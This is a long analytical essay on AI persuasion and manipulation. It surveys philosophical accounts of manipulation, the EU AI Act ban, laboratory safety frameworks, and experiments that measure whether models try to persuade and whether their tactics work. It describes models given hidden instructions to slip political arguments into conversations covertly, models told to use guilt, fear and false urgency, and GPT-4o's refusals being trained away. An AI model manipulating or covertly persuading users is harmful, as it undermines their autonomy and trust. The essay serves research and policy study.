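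In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the three opinion studies for their views again. The models appeared to keep at least as large a share of their effect as human persuaders did, even though their long, instant messages may have left people less time to think of objections. However, the estimates are too rough to compare the two shares reliably. The models' remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or roughly 3% to 26% of the original. The human persuaders' remaining effect could be anywhere from below zero to 1.9 pp, which is also 26% of the original. The researchers had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance.

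The follow-up makes it unlikely that people moved the slider merely to please the researchers, because they would have had little reason to do so again ten months later. But it can't show how they reached their opinions. None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to think carefully and others to rely on cues, so a change might last because people thought carefully, because a claim was especially memorable, or because the subject never came up again.

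There is also no comparable follow-up for false claims. Before the study ended, Costello and colleagues had to correct everyone they had misled, so they couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. Someone who reasoned carefully from an invented figure might hold on to the conclusion as firmly as if the figure had been real.

Arguments about how to judge evidence, unlike facts about one event, could also affect what people believe about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. People who had discussed the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan and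 found no difference between the groups in conspiracy beliefs about it, although people who had talked to the model scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. The model had urged caution more often when discussing the Trump attempt, which might explain why those conversations affected beliefs about a later event, but people also believed fewer conspiracy theories about the church shooting to begin with.

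## When persuasion counts as manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that process by deceiving them. Manipulation in this sense can include argument. If a chatbot invents a figure and someone reasons carefully from it, most people would say the chatbot manipulated her, even though she did her own thinking. Persuasion that contains no argument, such as a kind word to someone who is trying to give up smoking, may not be manipulation.

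The Google DeepMind paper *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. It defines rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the two often occur together. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about his body.

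They also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Someone may have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to it. The outcome is bad, but nobody manipulated anyone. So we can't tell from a conversation's outcome whether it was manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main proposals, several of which start from the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, that idea covers very few kinds of influence. It would include subliminal messages and hypnosis if they worked as well as people imagine, but not exaggeration or guilt trips, because their victims still deliberate.

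Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum more usefully define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person in a way she isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". In a fuller definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, Susser and his coauthors add that the manipulator exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. This fits a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, knowing that "10% die" would put him off. It doesn't fit nagging or peer pressure, which are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's aim has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his aim obvious.

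A second account treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of this approach disagree about whose standards count. For Noggle, the manipulator must regard the belief or feeling as faulty, while for others, such as Jason Hanna, it must actually be faulty.

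Charm and nagging don't obviously trick anyone, which is why other philosophers describe some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it and could refuse, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward. Most philosophers who accept this account think that pressure and trickery are both kinds of manipulation.

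That leaves open what trickery and pressure have in common. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* also warns that definitions listing several alternatives are hard to turn into rules for designers. In more recent work, Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement.

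Michael Klenk looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. He thinks manipulators are careless: they try to influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. They needn't want to trick anyone. This makes his account easier to apply to AI, where, as Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* points out, people with no bad intentions may manipulate others unwittingly.

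In the 2025 political experiments, the system that chose replies by their predicted effect on opinion didn't score them on whether they gave good reasons. On Klenk's account, a campaign that used this system and didn't care about reasons either would be manipulating people, even when the chosen reply happened to be a sound argument. Similarly, a doctor who chooses drugs by tossing a coin treats her patients badly even when she picks the right drug.

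Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation shades into ordinary influence and isn't typically bad, since people constantly use it to smooth over awkward moments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that it can be defined precisely, but he argues for a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

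### Testing the rule on five cases

The table applies the four accounts to five things a chatbot might write. Because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions or attitudes of its own, "operator" here means whoever gave the chatbot its task.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true story that arouses fitting pity | No | No | No | Only if the operator would have used it whether or not it was relevant |
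| A guilt-laden reply to a goodbye | No, unless a hidden business motive is enough | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Yes | Yes, if the operator cares only about keeping people online |
| A flood of accurate but one-sided claims | Yes, if the person can't easily tell that they are one-sided | Yes, if the operator wants the person to think they are the whole picture | Only if it wears the person down | Yes, if the operator cares only about their effect |
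| A confident false statistic | Yes, if the person can't easily find out that it is false | Yes, though perhaps only if the operator knows it is false | No | Yes, if the operator doesn't care whether it is true |
| Open encouragement to keep a resolution | No | No | Hardly any | No |

The last case is the clearest counterexample to the rule, because it shows persuasion without argument that isn't manipulation. Suppose the resident's neighbour has decided to cycle to work and has asked a chatbot to help her stick to it. One wet morning it writes that she has managed nine days in a row and should get her coat on. The chatbot gives her no new argument, but it hides nothing, tells her nothing false and applies only the pressure she asked for.

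The rule distinguishes arguments from encouragement only if reminding people of their reasons doesn't count as an argument. A defender of the rule could still say that the message contains an argument because it reminds her of reasons she already has, but the rule would then be much the same as Klenk's account.

It also matters where the resolution came from. In the petition experiments, people had made their pledges only minutes earlier, after the model prompted them. Reminding people of such a pledge may serve the operator's plans more than their own.

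Helping someone keep a resolution that is entirely their own doesn't make every method acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be right to do so, but a method that wasn't manipulative would still have been better. Many philosophers conclude that manipulation always counts against an action, even when other considerations outweigh it.

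The accounts differ most sharply on the goodbye case. A companion chatbot tells a user who is about to go to bed that it exists only for her and asks how she can leave. This isn't hidden influence, because she can see exactly what the chatbot is doing, although she may not know that the company earns more if she stays. It is clearly pressure. It is also trickery if it makes her feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong, and closing an app at bedtime presumably wrongs nobody. By contrast, if a friend makes her feel guilty for forgetting a promise to drive her mother to hospital, the guilt fits what she did.

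Pressure seems to explain the companion experiments better than trickery does, since many people kept replying even though they still wanted to leave.

### Feelings that show people reasons

The rule is harder to apply to pity, because it's unclear whether a sad story is an argument. Suppose the resident already accepts that the congestion charge would prevent 40 hospital stays a year. The chatbot then tells her the true story of the boy by the ring road, whose asthma the traffic made worse. She learns nothing new about how many children the charge would help, but she now understands what a winter in and out of hospital is like for a seven-year-old, and her support for the charge rises.

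If feelings are never rational, the chatbot has influenced her by non-rational means, which some versions of the bypassing account would count as manipulation. Those versions would also count much ordinary moral persuasion as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which don't seem manipulative even to people who already know the risks. It also mentions appeals to the Golden Rule, which get people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do.

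A better view is that a feeling can make people notice a reason, or take one seriously. El-Sayed and colleagues accept this when they write that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account. This view also follows from Aristotle's idea that pity involves a belief about undeserved suffering. If the belief is true and the charge would reduce that suffering, her pity responds to a good reason for supporting the charge. She already had the same reason from the figure of 40 hospital stays, but she may not have appreciated how much it mattered.

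This defence is limited because a fitting feeling can still be out of proportion. The cleaners who drive in at five in the morning and would struggle to pay the charge also deserve sympathy, but the chatbot didn't mention them. By Noggle's standard for attention, the resident may be thinking too much about one boy and too little about everyone else. To decide whether the story manipulated her, we would need to know how much pity is appropriate, and people who disagree about the charge will probably disagree about that too.

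The bypassing account has a related problem. If only some emotional appeals are appeals to reason, we need a way to identify them, which is close to what the definition was supposed to provide.

One proposed test is whether the persuader is sincere. The political theorist Keith Dowding suggests that in ideal democratic debate, people wouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. If language models feel nothing, they could never meet this standard, even when telling the true story about the boy. That seems too strict, because the boy's illness is an equally good reason for pity whoever describes it. Sincerity matters more when the speaker's own feelings are supposed to be the reason, as when a companion chatbot says it will miss the user.

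### Arguments that manipulate

The false statistic shows that persuading someone with an argument can still be manipulation, because the lie works through the resident's own reasoning. On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons in order to stop them from responding well.

The accounts disagree about false claims that nobody intended. If a model makes up a figure and the operator believes it, then by Noggle's original standard the operator has made an error but hasn't manipulated anyone. For Klenk, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the operator cared about the truth. Telling GPT-4o to persuade with facts made its claims less accurate. A campaign that knew this and still used the instruction without checking the claims would probably count as careless.

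People who have been misled may also not realise that they have grounds to complain. Costello and colleagues found that people who had heard a model argue for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those who had heard it argue against one. A user's report that she felt fairly treated is therefore weak evidence that the operator's model did not manipulate her.

The chatbot can also manipulate with accurate claims, for example by reporting the drop in traffic but not the later rise. This omission is both hidden influence and trickery if the operator meant the resident to think she had heard the whole story and she couldn't easily tell that she hadn't. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features of AI models that can contribute to manipulation.

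But everyone who gives information has to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a nutrition label may steer people towards thinking about health and away from taste. Choosing deliberately what to leave out may still do extra harm, even though some selection is inevitable. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door so that he misses his interview.

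Openness is a more promising defence. People expect a barrister to argue for only one side, and allow for it. If a chatbot announced that the mayor's office had told it to argue for the charge, the resident would know to look elsewhere for the other side. She might still end up with a one-sided view, but the operator would not have hidden the reason for it. Whether AI deserves the same allowance is open to dispute. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people.

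A model can announce its aim and still overload the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues write that using technical language a listener can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if the arguments are good. Arguments that are easy to understand one at a time may also be manipulative if they arrive too fast to assess. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with expert humans, the unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation, and few people could check even a third of that many.

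Whether a flood of claims is manipulative depends partly on why it persuades. It gives a person reasons if she responds to the content of the claims. If their number impresses her, it exploits a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation if it also damages her decision-making. The experiments haven't settled whether this method, the most persuasive that researchers have found, works by giving people reasons, bypassing their judgement, or both.

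### Does secrecy make persuasion stronger or worse?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that covert argument about a universal basic income moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21. This result is at odds with the common assumption that covert influence is dangerous because nobody can resist what they don't notice.

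The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant before the covert arguments began. For the covert group, they then added an instruction headed "Private confidential goals". It told the model to slip one or two sentences for or against a basic income into conversations about subjects such as jobs, money or taxes, at most once per conversation. Another model checked these remarks. If one at the end of a reply seemed forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

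The assistant had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then gave all participants an economics news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

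Rarity alone doesn't explain the small effect. On an index of three questions, the covert assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations on average, including those of people who never saw an argument. To estimate the effect on people who did, the researchers divided this by the increase in the share of people who received one, which was 51 percentage points:

effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

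That is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36. The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected people only through those arguments. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many arguments as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

The comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the two kinds of conversation differed in much more than secrecy. In conversations where the covert assistant raised basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. It mentioned the subject in passing while people were thinking about something else, often weeks before the final survey. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and people gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

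In the same study, a test before the main experiment suggests that a hidden slant can change opinions when people are paying attention to the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had told to present social media favourably to some participants and to be balanced with others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A cleaner test of secrecy would give everyone the same conversation about basic income and tell only half of them beforehand which side the chatbot would favour.

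People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than those in the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (0.11 standard deviations). The researchers conclude that a company would have trouble persuading users both covertly and effectively. To have more influence, the assistant would need to raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, and users would then be more likely to notice.

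None of this settles whether covert persuasion is wrong. A hidden attempt to change someone's politics can wrong her even if it fails. If a company secretly tried to change its customers' politics through an assistant, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could object that the company had hidden its influence. Noggle could object that it had encouraged the false belief that the assistant was only trying to help. Both objections would apply whether opinions moved by 1 point or 21.

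The experiment is easier to defend, since participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information. Ordinary users of an assistant haven't agreed to anything comparable. The terms of service might disclose the influence, but few users would read them, so it would remain hidden from most.

The 21-point effect also doesn't show that the open conversation was manipulative. The chatbot may have given people good reasons they hadn't heard before. But the conversation was "open" only in that the chatbot plainly argued against people's views, and it could still have left out important facts. The size of an effect matters for a different question, how much is at stake. The researchers point out that even a 1-point shift could matter in a close election.

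### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers anyone who sells or uses an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
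- **Distortion of behaviour:** the aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Significant harm:** the resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission has published guidelines explaining how it interprets these conditions. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the conditions mean (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

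The EU AI Act's list of techniques covers more than hidden influence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first draft mentioned only subliminal techniques, and manipulative and deceptive ones were added after amendments from the European Parliament. The guidelines also cover people who notice an attempt to influence them but can't resist it, which brings the law closer to the pressure account. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training. But it doesn't apply if such behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. That is similar to asking, as Klenk does, whether someone was careless.

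The law doesn't treat persuasion as manipulation just because it lacks argument. The European Commission's guidelines describe lawful persuasion as appealing to "reason and emotions" while being open about the system's aims, giving accurate information and leaving people free to choose. A true and relevant story about a sick child could easily qualify. But the guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling that even accurate information can mislead people if the way a seller presents it distorts their decisions, so a flood of one-sided facts might count as a prohibited technique.

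The harm condition excludes from the ban many cases that philosophers would call manipulative. The main kinds of harm that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The influence is deliberately hidden, but the ban doesn't cover it because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Nor does the ban cover a companion chatbot that makes itself more appealing to keep users engaged, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm such as unhealthy dependence. A single guilt-laden reply to a user's goodbye would therefore probably be legal under Article 5, but an app that made lonely users dependent on it and put them at risk of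 suicide might not be.

A company that secretly told its assistant to argue about basic income could well escape the ban too. The hidden instruction might count as a manipulative technique, and the tiny effect wouldn't necessarily exempt the company, since an aim to distort behaviour is enough. But regulators would still have to identify a significant harm. Changing someone's mind about a welfare policy doesn't injure them or cost them money. The guidelines say that broader harm to society can add to injury or financial loss, but they don't clearly say that it is enough by itself.

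## How tests could detect manipulation

Applying the EU's ban would take different kinds of evidence for a manipulative technique and for its effect. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot manipulated the resident into supporting the congestion charge. It could search the transcript for tactics such as guilt or false urgency. It could also compare her support, and that of others like her, with a control group's. Or it could test whether the tactics would have raised support without any reasons.

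Existing tests mostly measure whether models try to influence people or whether they succeed. A transcript full of appeals to guilt doesn't show that those appeals persuaded anyone, and a large persuasive effect can also come from good reasons. An effect that occurs when the model gives no reasons is more suspicious, but it could still come from harmless encouragement.

### Whether models try

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only whether a model is willing to try to persuade. The researchers tell one model to persuade someone of a statement. A second model plays that person, starting with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the two talk for three rounds. A third model labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.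 The 600 statements range from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder. No real person reads the messages, so researchers can test topics on which persuading people would be indefensible.

All the models tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the 100 most harmful statements, GPT-4o tried 59 times. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently worked better against requests for help with acts such as murder than against requests to persuade someone to commit them. Before further training designed to remove those safeguards, GPT-4o refused to persuade between 9% and 39% of the time, depending on the type of harm. Afterward, it refused 2% of the time or less. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but researchers can run the test on a new one in about ten minutes.

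An attempt to persuade isn't necessarily manipulative. Kowal and colleagues count any message that apparently aims to change a person's beliefs or intentions as an attempt to persuade, so an accurate case for recycling and a threat both count. Their test can find models that will argue for terrible things, but it doesn't identify the methods those models use.

### Whether the tactics work

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) counted manipulative tactics and measured changes in belief and behaviour in the same experiments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they report nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements.

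About a third of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro after researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was not told to use such tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

A judging model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

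- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The table gives the results for public policy, with the percentages of people calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Result | Told to use tactics | Given only a hidden goal | Cards |
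|---|---|---|---|
| Model replies containing a tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | not applicable |
| People on the other side who switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who gave up some of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic but made hardly any difference to what people believed or did. A laboratory that only counted tactics would therefore have judged the model much more dangerous with this instruction, even though measuring its effect on people would have shown no clear difference.

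The tactics may still work in other settings. Among people choosing a supplement, 55% switched to the one they initially liked less when the researchers told the model to use tactics, compared with 41% when it had only the hidden goal and 46% when people read cards. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether tactics caused the difference. The milder instruction also banned deception, which could also explain the difference.

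In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. The model may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that fear backfires. The cards used for comparison also argued for one side, so the table shows what a conversation adds to a set of written arguments, not the conversation's full persuasive effect.

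### Success without a search for tactics

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Yale researchers Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested only how well models persuade. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on raising the American minimum wage and lowering college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, talking to a model raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video. A campaign video raised it by 13.5 points.

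In the second experiment, the average effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. This ranking may help a laboratory judge how much its model could influence an election, but it can't show which model is the most manipulative, because a model that relied entirely on excellent evidence could still rank first.

The Yale results also complicate the case that models persuade through facts. The information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-5 had an effect of 11.0 points with the information prompt and 20.4 with the plain one. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt, at 12.7 points against 17.1. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 did better with it, but by less than 1 point, which could be due to chance.

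Newer models may offer plenty of facts without being asked, in which case telling them to focus on facts mainly discourages other methods. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by writing to a representative. Opinions moved further in conversations where it did this more, while naming sources and giving numbers made no clear difference. But a model is more likely to suggest such action once someone has begun to agree with it, so the agreement could have caused the suggestion.

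### What the laboratories' safety frameworks cover

Google used early results from its manipulation studies to assess Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, was still the latest in September. This version defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

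Google's level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory, applies to a model whose manipulative capabilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". For models at this level, Google recommends stronger security against insiders and outside attackers who aren't working for a state. Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, which covers weapons and a model's capacity for stealth but not manipulation.

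Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a newer model, classes manipulation as a misuse risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It assesses the model against the critical level and includes testing by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on weapons and cyberattacks but none on manipulation.

Other leading developers have given persuasion less prominence in their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other measures, such as its usage rules. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion.

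Google's definition is hard to apply because it combines manipulative ability with changes in belief and behaviour, and the two didn't go together in the company's own policy experiment. To decide that a model has crossed the threshold, Google would need evidence that manipulation caused the changes. Adding a score for tactics to a score for persuasion wouldn't provide that evidence.

### Agreeing on what counts as a tactic

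People or models have to recognize tactics before they can count them. Researchers often measure how well two coders agree with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders read 100 replies and each marks three as using false urgency, but only one reply is on both lists. They agree on 96 replies, but 95 of those are replies that neither marked. Coders who each marked 3% of replies at random would agree on about 94.2% of them, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) ÷ (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31.

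Something similar may have happened in the 2026 audit of everyday conversations. Two experts labelled 53 AI replies for Poungpeth and colleagues, using a list of 40 techniques. After they discussed their disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was 0.60 averaged over techniques and 0.85 with all labels pooled. Pooling gives more weight to common techniques, such as logical appeals, so the gap suggests that the experts agreed less about rare ones.

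With only 53 replies, some techniques may have appeared only once or twice, so a single disagreement would greatly lower that technique's kappa. But both figures were about 0.91 for 65 human comments, so techniques may also be harder to tell apart in AI replies.

A model used to detect manipulation can also overestimate how often a rare tactic occurs. Suppose a chatbot uses false urgency in 2% of its replies, and the judging model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7% of all replies, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong.

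Akbulut and colleagues' judging model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples chosen with experts. On a set of difficult replies, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time, where random guessing would have matched about half. The human labels weren't a reliable standard either. On a small sample of the difficult replies, the experts' agreement with the judging model was 0.15 on a kappa-like scale, where 0 means chance agreement, and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05.

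More training for coders would help only if the definitions were right. In the Google study, an appeal to fear counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates a danger or makes one up, so a coder has to know how much the traffic harms children. An appeal to guilt counts whether or not the guilt is deserved. A chatbot that reminded a user of her broken promise to drive her mother to hospital would therefore score as manipulative, although on Noggle's account her guilt would be appropriate.

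Coders disagree even when the definition is broad. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, three coders had to decide only whether a message was an attempt to persuade, and their kappa was 0.57. Kowal and colleagues had, however, deliberately included many borderline messages. The model they used as a judge agreed somewhat better with the coders' majority, at 0.66. It was much worse at grading the strength of an attempt, and on a 100-step scale it did hardly better than chance.

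### Testing on simulated people

Testing manipulative tactics on real people can harm them, so researchers often have models play the people being persuaded. But models and people aren't persuaded by the same things. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and had eight models, including GPT-5.5, play the people whose opinions the replies had challenged. They then compared the models' judgements with the deltas the real posters had awarded to replies that changed their minds.

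Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded the real posters 41.7% of the time, but the models only 24.3% of the time on average. Replies that combined emotion, argument and an appeal to credibility persuaded the models more often than the posters, at 65.9% compared with 57.1%. A laboratory that tested a purely emotional tactic on simulated people could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

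The size of that gap is uncertain. Only about 60 of the roughly 6,000 replies (1%) were purely emotional, so the human figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Another model classified which replies were purely emotional. The researchers had also chosen equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful replies, so 41.7% means that purely emotional replies did somewhat worse than the average reply in the collection, not that emotional appeals usually work that often.

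Simulated people can also change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a model, the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the persuader was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. They think the share rose because the simulated participants talked differently from the real ones. A simulation could therefore overstate how often a model tries to manipulate people and, if the tactics are emotional, understate how well it succeeds.

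More realistic simulations may help. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated listener with several linked beliefs. A program stores each belief as a probability and adjusts it after every message, and a language model then puts the updated beliefs into words. If the resident were simulated this way, a claim about bus times could change her belief about commuting, which would then change her support for the charge.

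A language model acting as judge gave these simulated people 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing a person. But the judge may share the blind spots of the models it was judging. Moore and colleagues also decided in advance whether each simulated person would respond to logic, emotion or authority, so any finding about how well emotion works on these simulated people would partly reflect that decision.

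Changing the type of simulated persuadee also changed which models looked most persuasive. A laboratory could therefore make its model look safer than a rival's just by choosing a different type of persuadee. Researchers could guard against this by repeating a small part of each simulated test with real people, using tactics mild enough to be ethical, and checking that the simulation predicts those results.

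### Separating arguments from emotion

To learn whether a chatbot can persuade without reasons, researchers have to remove the reasons. The version of *Just the facts* without counterevidence did this for conspiracy beliefs. A fuller experiment would vary arguments and emotional appeals separately. Suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 residents to four groups of 1,000 and find these invented effects on support for the congestion charge:

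| | No emotional appeal | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **No arguments** | 0 pp (control) | 3 pp |
| **Arguments** | 9 pp | 10 pp |

The control group talks to the same chatbot for the same time about something unrelated. The standard deviation of the ratings within each group is 15 points. A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment. For the difference between any two groups, it is:

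15 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.67 pp

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. This gives an interval of 7.7 to 10.3 percentage points for the effect of arguments alone, and 1.7 to 4.3 for emotion alone. Adding emotion to arguments raises the effect by an estimated 1 point, with an interval of −0.3 to 2.3, so the researchers can't rule out that it adds nothing.

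They might be tempted to conclude that emotion works only without arguments, because one result is clearly above zero and the other isn't. That doesn't follow, since two estimates can fall on either side of the line and still be too close to tell apart. The researchers need to test the interaction, which is how much the effect of emotion changes when arguments are present:

interaction = (10 − 9) − (3 − 0) = −2 pp

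This calculation uses all four groups, so it is subject to more chance variation. Its standard error is 15 × √(4/1,000) ≈ 0.95 pp, and its interval runs from about −3.9 to −0.1 pp. Emotion seems to add less when the chatbot also gives arguments, but the interval barely excludes zero. If the true interaction were −2 pp, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 56% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly 1,800 people per group.

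The 10 pp effect of the full conversation doesn't divide neatly between arguments and emotion. Removing the arguments reduces the effect by 7 pp, and removing the emotion reduces it by 1 pp. Either ingredient can supply the remaining 2 pp when the other is missing. Arguments therefore account for 90% of the effect if we count what they produce alone (9 pp), or 70% if we count what is lost without them (7 pp).

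The 3 pp gain from emotion alone would show that the chatbot can change opinions without giving arguments, provided that the researchers had really removed them. That is difficult with the story of the boy by the ring road, because his illness is itself a reason to reduce traffic. It would help to add a group that hears an equally sad story about a child whose illness has nothing to do with traffic. If this story raised support for the charge just as much, people would not be treating the boy's illness as a reason, and the chatbot would be exploiting misplaced pity. If only the boy's story raised support, people's pity would at least be relevant to the decision.

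Nor would the 9 pp from arguments clear the chatbot of manipulation, since it might have invented or cherry-picked its figures.

### Checks after the conversation

Researchers can look for some of these problems by giving people new information or asking them again. Each check suits a different account of manipulation.

| Check | Result that would suggest manipulation | Account it tests |
|---|---|---|
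| Tell people who wanted to persuade them | Support falls once they know the chatbot's aim | Hidden influence |
| Give them the counterarguments the chatbot left out | Support falls because they had taken its case for the whole picture | Hidden influence and trickery |
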